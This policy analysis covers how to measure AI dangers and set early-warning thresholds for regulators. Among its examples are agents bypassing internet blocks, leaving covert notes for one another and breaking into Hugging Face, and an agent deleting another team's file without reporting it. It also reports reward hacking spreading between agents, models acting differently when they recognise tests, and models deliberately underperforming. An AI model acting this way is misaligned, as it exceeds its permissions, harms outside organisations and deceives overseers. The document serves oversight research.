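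Forecasts provide some basis for choosing it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. These are opinions about a rare event, but the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the first trial's results and one another's forecasts, so a second trial might bring more agreement.

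Trial results would still apply to models that developers will soon replace. To keep up, researchers could run trials continuously and add a group for each major new model. They could also give every model in the trials the same written tests. If written scores turned out to track success in the lab, officials could use a score on the written test, which takes only hours, to decide when a model needs review.

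## Can loss of control and automated AI research be measured?

Hacking and biology tests mostly measure what people could do with a model. Loss of control is a danger from the model itself, acting outside its developer's direction in ways the developer can't readily correct or stop. Automated AI research could make every danger arrive sooner, because better models would follow one another faster. People often discuss the two together, but they require three separate measurements: how long a model can work alone, how often it breaks its instructions, and how much AI speeds up the developer's own research.

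A model can rate high on one of these and low on the others. For example, a weak model that cheats on half its tasks is mostly a nuisance, and a model that follows instructions might still double the pace of its developer's research.

Abilities, tendencies and the pace of research each need a different kind of evidence. One success on a hard task shows that a model has an ability. To learn its tendencies, testers have to count how often it misbehaves over many tasks, because one instance of good behaviour shows very little. The pace of research depends on a whole company, so no test of a single model can measure it.

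### How long a model can work alone

The best-known measure of ability is METR's time horizon. Like UK AISI's version for hacking, it is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here, t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

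METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 per cent. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope (k) of about 0.6 and predicts success on about 66 per cent of four-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

The choice of success rate affects how fast progress appears to be. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had a 50 per cent horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 55 minutes. Between the two models, the 50 per cent horizon nearly doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by about a quarter.

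For loss of control, the horizon at the higher success rate is probably more relevant than the 50 per cent horizon, because a model that tries to evade its developer may alert staff the first time it fails, whereas a criminal can retry a failed attack. If a plan has five stages and the model completes each with 80 per cent reliability, the plan succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). The 50 per cent horizon is still useful as an earlier warning.

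The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate. If a government set an alert threshold at a quarter of the time horizon that worries it, two doublings would separate the levels. Officials would have 14 months' warning at the older rate and 7 at the newer one.

The newer rate may be partly due to METR's choice of tasks, since they are coding tasks and developers concentrate on coding. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved some of METR's hardest problems, leaving too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Stronger models released since then make this problem worse. The test could still show that a model had passed a level well within the test's range, such as four hours, which is all that a trigger needs. But officials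 couldn't be sure that the model would do as well in ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work.

A long time horizon also doesn't show that a model could keep itself running against its developer's wishes. UK AISI therefore tests the component skills of self-replication in controlled settings. To replicate itself, a model would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its own parameters, set up the copy on another machine and keep it running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also assesses self-replication as one of five dangers.

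Separate tests allow partial credit, but an average of the scores can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds at the four skills 90, 80, 70 and 10 per cent of the time. The average is 62.5 per cent, but its chance of completing all four in sequence is only

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

An alert threshold should therefore depend on the weakest essential skill, because an improvement there would change the result most.

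### How often a model breaks its instructions

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out a task with tools) satisfies the check on its work without doing the job as intended. The test covers 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

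OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer is a poor predictor of a particular model's rate, since two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent of runs.

Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but small ones may be. Each variant ran five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. If the total is near that minimum, 0.8 per cent is about one run, and the test can't reliably rank the best models. A low rate can still mean a lot of misbehaviour, since a model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times.

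A trigger based on these rates makes sense only if cheating on low-stakes tasks predicts worse behavior. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that it does. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument because it began as cheating. OpenAI (2026) says its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test and went after the answers in Hugging Face's database.

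However, agents' tendency to cheat depends heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat, 94 per cent also cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34 per cent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

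Testing one agent at a time would miss most of this. If a developer runs its models in large teams, evaluators need to test them in teams, and a legal limit on the cheating rate would have to specify how the agents are arranged.

Testers also have to recognise cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human and AI judges can be unreliable, and builds tasks with planted shortcuts so that software can detect when a model uses one. This makes cheating easier to count, though a model may find a shortcut nobody planted. NIST staff searched old test records and confirmed by hand each case of cheating they reported, but NIST warns that the search may have missed others. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use.

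### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes two months of earlier signs. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't finish its task offline tried to bypass the block on internet access. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

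On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said the evaluation did not need to stop. The shared service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

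According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm.

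Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models tend to override restrictions. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Both companies had a problem with containment, but only OpenAI's models clearly overrode a restriction, by getting through controls meant to keep them in.

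### Is an incident a better trigger than a test?

An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score, and it can reveal behaviour that testers did not think to look for or that is too rare for a test to catch. Three cases in Anthropic's 141,000 records is about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 125 runs would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least one case, and testers would need about 141,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The comparison is rough because the records cover many different models and tasks.

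Incident triggers should include near misses, which helps answer the usual objection that an incident comes too late. A trigger that required real harm to an outside company would not have started a review until July. The events of 26 May would have started one more than six weeks before the break-in if the trigger had been a model gaining access that nobody had granted it.

A broad definition of loss of control includes many trivial cases. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. The site rates 121 as severe and 1,468 as negligible, but software assigned the labels and nobody has verified the reports. The total also rises when more people use agents or post about them, so a raw count is weak evidence of whether models are getting worse.

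METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller and more careful catalogue. In 25 of its cases, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. None of these agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A law could use defeating monitoring as a practical threshold, because a model that did so would be more dangerous and would make all later incident counts less reliable.

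The more serious problem is that an incident trigger, like any reporting duty, gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched. For an incident trigger to work, companies must also be required to keep records and examine them regularly. Incidents then seem the better trigger for rare and severe misbehaviour, while tests remain better for comparing models before many people rely on them.

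### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

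The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

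Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two findings could both be right, because the companies may use AI differently, but they used different indexes and Google assessed itself. In an interview published on 29 November, Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

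Anthropic's safety policy contains the closest thing to a legal threshold. The threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" twice the previous rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a 9-fold yearly improvement would become 81-fold.

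In its August risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended IPO filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

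No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, two honest evaluators could disagree for months about whether a company had doubled its pace. Including expected progress sensibly lets a company act before the doubling is proven, but a regulator would then be relying on a private forecast. An alert threshold of 1.5 would be easier to apply. METR's main estimate would have met it, but the estimate that includes other companies' models would not, so the law would have to specify the method as well as the threshold.

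### Which indicators might give earlier warning

Faster progress is a late signal because evaluators need months of results to see it. Changes inside the company might show up sooner. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself.

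It would be a mistake to treat faster researchers and faster progress as the same thing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the first must be much larger. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power, so if computing power grows as before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, and the labour must be worth

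2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as much.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates the current figure at perhaps ten, because new ideas get harder to find. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

Simpler measures can mislead in either direction. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) considered what this implies for their total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each line of code is worth as much as before, one standard economic formula puts output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level.

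Timing people at work has also become harder. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR (2026) tried to update this result, but it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers had become faster with AI, but it has only very weak evidence of how much faster.

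Surveys are cheaper but have problems too. METR (2026) separates speed from value in its staff survey, because people with AI may do extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, but METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

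| Indicator | Where the evidence comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Company records | The share can be high without faster progress, as Google DeepMind reported |
| Code merged per researcher | Company records | More code may not mean more research |
| Share of experiments that AI designs and runs | Company records | People may still choose every question that matters |
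| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Surveys | People misjudge it, and extra tasks may have little value |
| Rate of progress, including unreleased models | Test scores over many months | It comes late and depends on the choice of benchmarks |

The share of experiments that AI designs and runs looks like the most promising indicator of automated AI research, because it measures the research itself and could rise before results improve. A regulator would have to define what counts as an experiment, since a company could otherwise change the share by splitting one large run into many small ones. Recording who chose each experiment, who could stop it and who checked the result would also help, because people might lose control at any of these points.

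### Why release is the wrong moment

A model can speed up research as soon as staff start using it, so a duty that begins at release starts too late to cover this earlier speed-up. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its report on the model.

Looking at public models alone can also hide the acceleration, which becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

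Loss of control can also occur before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the summer's incidents at both companies began in internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Most of the Hugging Face activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty triggered by release would not have covered it.

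Evaluators can cover internal use by testing each model before staff start using it, as the draft SAFE AI Act would require, or by reviewing the largest developers at least every six months, as in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

Neither approach would have been enough for OpenAI's prototype. The first signs appeared during training runs, before there was a finished model to submit. A rule that applied only once many employees used a model would have missed the prototype, because only a few did. If a six-monthly review had ended in April, the next would not have come until October. Near misses would also need to trigger a review, whatever the model's stage of development. Companies could also be required to notify evaluators before giving a model new powers, such as launching large experiments or changing the code that trains its successor.

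### Secrecy, burden and verification

Companies object that internal reviews would expose trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a method that speeds up research would be valuable to competitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public assessment, saying that the evidence could help other developers. But METR's staff did see it, which suggests that the need for secrecy is a reason to limit what companies publish, not what evaluators can inspect. Outsiders who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment. A government evaluator with the same access could check that judgment if the evaluator's own security were good enough.

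The burden depends on what sets off the review. Developers produce many intermediate versions of each model, and a full evaluation of each would be impractical. Suppose five companies each had 50 versions a year and an evaluation took a team 15 days. That would come to 5 × 50 × 15 = 3,750 team-days, compared with 300 for testing their 20 releases. Company-wide reviews are much cheaper. METR's assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Two such reviews a year at each of five companies would take

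5 × 2 × 27.5 = 275 person-weeks,

which is about six full-time staff. Checking incidents and safeguards would add to this, but the total would still be small for a government office. Anthropic's policy also accepts that one risk analysis can cover a broad group of models.

Verification is the hardest of the three. Anyone can see a release, but only the company knows when its staff start using a model or what they let it do. A company could describe months of real work as testing. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to track how far AI has automated their research, but expect them to be reluctant to share the results because of competition and fear of regulation.

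Anthropic's policy promises comprehensive logs of all critical AI development activities, which would help with measurement. An inspector could compare a sample of such logs with computing bills and staff interviews. Outside reviewers have already done some of this with a company's consent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered internal as well as external use and drew on an unredacted draft. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on internal deployment and AI self-improvement, so companies can evidently report on these subjects. A law would have to make access compulsory, because companies with the most to hide are unlikely to grant it voluntarily.

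### What would justify a legal duty

Researchers could check these indicators against later events to find out whether they should have legal force. For time horizons, they would need longer tasks that the best models still fail, and messier tasks taken from real work. If models with longer horizons also did better at the messy tasks, a model's time horizon could reasonably trigger a review.

Researchers could compare Gray Swan's cheating rates with the number of serious incidents per million tasks in monitored use of the same models. A trigger based on the test would be justified if the models that cheated most also had the highest rates of serious incidents. If the ranking of models changed completely once they worked in teams, researchers would need to redesign the test before basing a trigger on it.

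Evaluators should measure how much AI speeds up research at several companies, with full access and one agreed method. Two teams should analyse the data separately, since a threshold is of little use if one team finds a speed-up of 1.4 and the other 1.9. They should also record each month the share of experiments that AI runs. If that share rose well before progress accelerated at more than one company, officials would have an early indicator that they could write into law. If it rose without any acceleration, as the share of AI-written code apparently did at Google DeepMind, they would need to look for another indicator.

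## How reliable and how early the warnings are

Officials who rely on an indicator need to know how often it is wrong and how much time it gives them to act. An accurate warning is of little use if it arrives the day before release and the repairs take six months.

### How a test can mislead

Many testing errors make a model look weaker than it is. One is weak elicitation, such as giving the model too little computing time. The Decoder reports that when the research firm Lyptus raised the token limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, the model's time horizon for hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus found that this time horizon doubles every 5.7 months across models, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress. An official who saw only the two-million-token result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with a higher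 limit.

Results also go out of date as tools and prompting improve. When the best models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can't show how far past a threshold a model is. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers usually examine one model at a time. An attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out to get past an obstacle that stops each model alone.

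Leaked test questions make a model look stronger than it is. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may be recalling the answers instead of working them out. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a newer form of the problem, in which a model recognises a benchmark and finds the answer key online. The score then partly measures skill at web research.

Some tests are badly made. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published reviews of a batch of benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little public information to judge four (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A regulator should get a review like this before writing any benchmark into a rule.

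### Models that recognise a test

Testers also have to consider whether the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Stronger models released since then can probably do better still.

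Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Other work suggests that recognition does affect results. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers encouraged it. But a model that thinks it is in a simulation may instead behave worse than it would in real use, because it expects no consequences.

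Researchers showed in 2025 that models can deliberately do badly on capability tests, though that doesn't mean they often do. The Frontier Model Forum treats an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason for more testing, which seems right. Success on a hacking task is more reliable evidence than failure, because a model can't fake a working exploit. Behaviour tests have no such check, since a model that follows its instructions may be well behaved or may only have recognised the test. A good result on a test of loss of control should therefore reassure officials less than a good result on a cyber test.

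### Missed dangers and false alarms

All these errors end in one of two mistakes, clearing a dangerous model or flagging a safe one. Suppose a testing office screens 40 new models a year, of which 4 are dangerous. The screen catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of the safe ones. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real error rates. In an average year the office gets

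- 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous models flagged,
- 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 dangerous models missed, and
- 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 false alarms.

Only a third of the 10.8 flagged models are dangerous, and the office misses a dangerous model about once every two and a half years.

The office can change these numbers by moving the score at which it flags a model. The table shows the effect of moving it, assuming the scores of dangerous and safe models follow bell curves of equal width.

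| Score needed to flag a model | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Full evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.9 | 0.1 | 18 | 21.9 |
| Middle (the example above) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| High | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

Moving from the middle score to the low one adds about 11 full evaluations a year and catches one more dangerous model every three years. If a full evaluation takes a team 15 days, as in earlier examples, catching each extra dangerous model takes about 500 team-days. That is little work if the model could help cause an epidemic but a lot if it could help someone deface websites, so the office should probably use different scores for different dangers.

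The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 of the 40 were dangerous, the same middle score would produce 0.9 correct alarms and 7.8 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Officials who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously, even though the screen is no worse than before.

Adding a second screen can work better than making the first one stricter. Suppose the office adds another screen with the same error rates and flags any model that fails either one. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 1 per cent of dangerous models (0.1 × 0.1) and raise about 13 false alarms, compared with 18 for the single strict screen. But the errors will often be correlated. Both screens will tend to miss the same dangerous models if both allow too little computing time or if the models recognise both as tests. The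 second screen should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the developer's own staff use the model.

### How far below the danger level to set the alert

A simple formula shows how much lower than the capability threshold the alert threshold must be. Suppose a measured ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *d* months, and a response takes *L* months. During the response the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), so

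alert threshold = capability threshold ÷ 2^(L/d).

If the ability doubles every 4 months and the response takes 3 months, the alert threshold should be about 59 per cent of the capability threshold. If the response takes 6 months, it should be about 35 per cent. For a capability threshold of eight-hour hacking tasks, the alert thresholds would be tasks of about 4.8 hours and 2.8 hours.

The table adds Lyptus's two estimates for hacking, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019.

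| Doubling time | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 5.7 months | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| 9.8 months | 81% | 65% | 43% |

Officials also have to add the gap between tests to *L*. If tests run every three months and a response takes three months, *L* should be 6.

The response isn't over until users have installed the repair, so *L* has to run until then. Publishing the repair may help attackers in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

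Some responses take so long that no alert could start them in time. If replacing a type of cryptography takes 18 months and the relevant ability doubles every 4 months, the alert threshold would have to be about 4 per cent of the capability threshold, and ordinary models would set it off. Governments therefore have to begin that kind of work without waiting for a test result.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly recommends that a hypothetical government-run AI project leave a significant buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that would halt development. It doesn't say how large the buffer should be, but the formula is one way to choose its size.

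### When steady doubling is a bad assumption

The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling. A test score of 60 per cent can't double, and neither can 12 completed steps out of 20. For these, officials would subtract the expected gain instead, which is how the practice network's alert was set at 16 steps. Subtraction also fails if models are stuck on one hard step and a new model suddenly completes it.

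The doubling time can also change. Suppose officials plan for a doubling every 4 months and a 6-month response, so they set the alert at 35 per cent of the capability threshold. If AI starts to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to 2 months, the model crosses the threshold 3 months after the alert, when the response is only half finished.

Recent models have exceeded the trend more than once. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so on UK AISI's hacking tests in spring 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general capability index, higher than the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These may be isolated jumps, but an office that had set its alerts by the older trends would have had less time than it planned for.

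*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 25 months to match the leader's current abilities at the low end of that range, and about 7 months at the high end. Barnett concludes that governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and should act conservatively.

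Officials should use a doubling time near the short end of the plausible range. If progress slows, the alert will come earlier than necessary and waste some of reviewers' time, but an alert that comes too late may leave no defence against a danger.

### Signals before a model is finished

An alert based on finished models can come only after the developer has trained them. To get an earlier warning, officials would need signals from before or during training.

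A developer can forecast a new model's capabilities by training several smaller models with the planned method, plotting their results against training compute, and extending the line to the new model's compute. Compute predicts individual skills poorly, so these forecasts can help developers decide when to book testers but are too uncertain to clear a model for release.

Developers can also test saved copies of a model during training. The Frontier Model Forum describes tracking benchmark scores, or how well the unfinished model predicts scientific and technical text. If the results differ sharply from those of earlier generations, the developer can run a full evaluation or tighten security before training ends. But an unfinished model hasn't had the later training that teaches it to use tools and follow instructions, so it may fail tasks that the final version will do easily. The Forum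 says predicting final abilities from early copies is still hard.

How often developers test also matters. Hastings-Woodhouse compared company policies as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's called for new evaluations each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If a new model used 100 times the effective compute of the last one, these rules would require six, three and two rounds of testing along the way, respectively.

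A more ambitious idea is to look inside the model for changes that come before an ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting points. The study tracked a simple ability, detecting that a sequence was repeating and continuing it correctly. In every model, this ability appeared after the formation of an internal component that tracks the previous word.

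When this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability. It gave a median of 975 training steps' warning, about 15 per cent of the training. A rule based on the model's prediction errors ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the ability was already emerging. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, on 20 new models with different settings. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

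To try to make the rule fail, Howe built an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not acquire the ability. The component formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Combining the rule with a second signal removed the false alarms. In related experiments, the warning systems Howe had tuned to give few false alarms worked worst after he changed the training method, which frontier developers often do.

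Nobody knows of a comparable component for hacking or weapons work, and Howe limits his claims to small models and abilities whose workings researchers already understand. For now, his methods are more useful to regulators than his results, because he reports lead time and false alarms together and measures false alarms on models he knows will never gain the ability. Frontier developers have few such models on which to test a warning system.

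### The lag before open-weight models catch up

Closed models give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, officials can estimate when anyone will be able to download a model that has it too.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus had estimated the lag at 5.7 months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the July figure of four to seven months, found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. Epoch AI estimated that the lag across all subjects had averaged four months since January 2026. These figures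 are fairly close, given that the groups used different tests.

The estimate has since passed a rough check. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released the model in October and published its parameters in November. The estimated gap of four to seven months after June implied that such a model would appear between October and January.

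The lag can be included in the lead-time formula. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for an ability, it will reach open-weight models five months after closed ones, and it doubles every four months. Defenders must then start four months before a closed model crosses the threshold, so the alert belongs at

1 ÷ 2^((9 − 5)/4) = 50 per cent of the capability threshold.

Without the lag, it would have to be at about 21 per cent. The allowance for the lag applies only to attackers who have to wait for an open model, not to someone who steals a closed model or gets round its safeguards, or to a model that escapes its developer's control.

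The real lag may also be shorter than the measured one. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. It also compared models using equal numbers of tokens, although open models can be much cheaper. One attempt on its main network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

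### Reporting across companies

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, but none dramatically changed policy on its own. Two proposals would have a government body collect warnings from every company.

The older one is the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee written while President Biden's reporting order was in force. It divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, may discover a dangerous ability. The coordinator receives their reports and decides who needs to see them. Defenders are the companies and agencies that can respond to the danger.

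In the memo's example, a company finds during development that its model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems by itself. It tells the coordinator, an office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The office passes the report to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which confirms that the model can find flaws in some older systems. CISA then arranges for critical infrastructure operators to use the model to find and repair those flaws before attackers find them. Other agencies would lead working groups on biological weapons, nuclear weapons, loss of control and other dangers.

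The memo estimates that the office would need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most reports would come from five to ten companies. In the longer study behind the memo, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) model the process on how security researchers privately report software flaws so that the maker can fix them before the public finds out.

Something like this happened informally when Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government. This suggests the basic route can work when companies cooperate and the danger is obvious. It doesn't show how an office would cope with hundreds of ambiguous reports, or whether companies would report findings that might delay a profitable release. Nobody has measured how long the steps would take, and all of them count towards *L*. The memo itself says the first version would be better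 at catching large jumps than gradual improvement.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA calls for a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior security officials. It would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities together and look for the most dangerous plausible explanation. One White House official would then have to decide what to do, and could order more testing. She says this needs no new law, which would make the council quick to set up but easy for a later administration to drop.

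### An index modelled on bank regulation

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for the models that AI companies use internally, similar to one used for banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators decided that checking banks one at a time was not enough, because many could take on the same risk together. Under the international Basel III rules, they can require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast across the economy.

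His Capability Surge Index would track how fast a measure of potential harm is rising across the largest laboratories. For each model, the measure is

effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1 that compare the model with the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with effective compute of 10^26 operations, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.25 would score 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 2 × 10^25. If its developer connected it to more systems and its reach rose to 0.5, the score would double without any further training, so a compute threshold would not detect the change.

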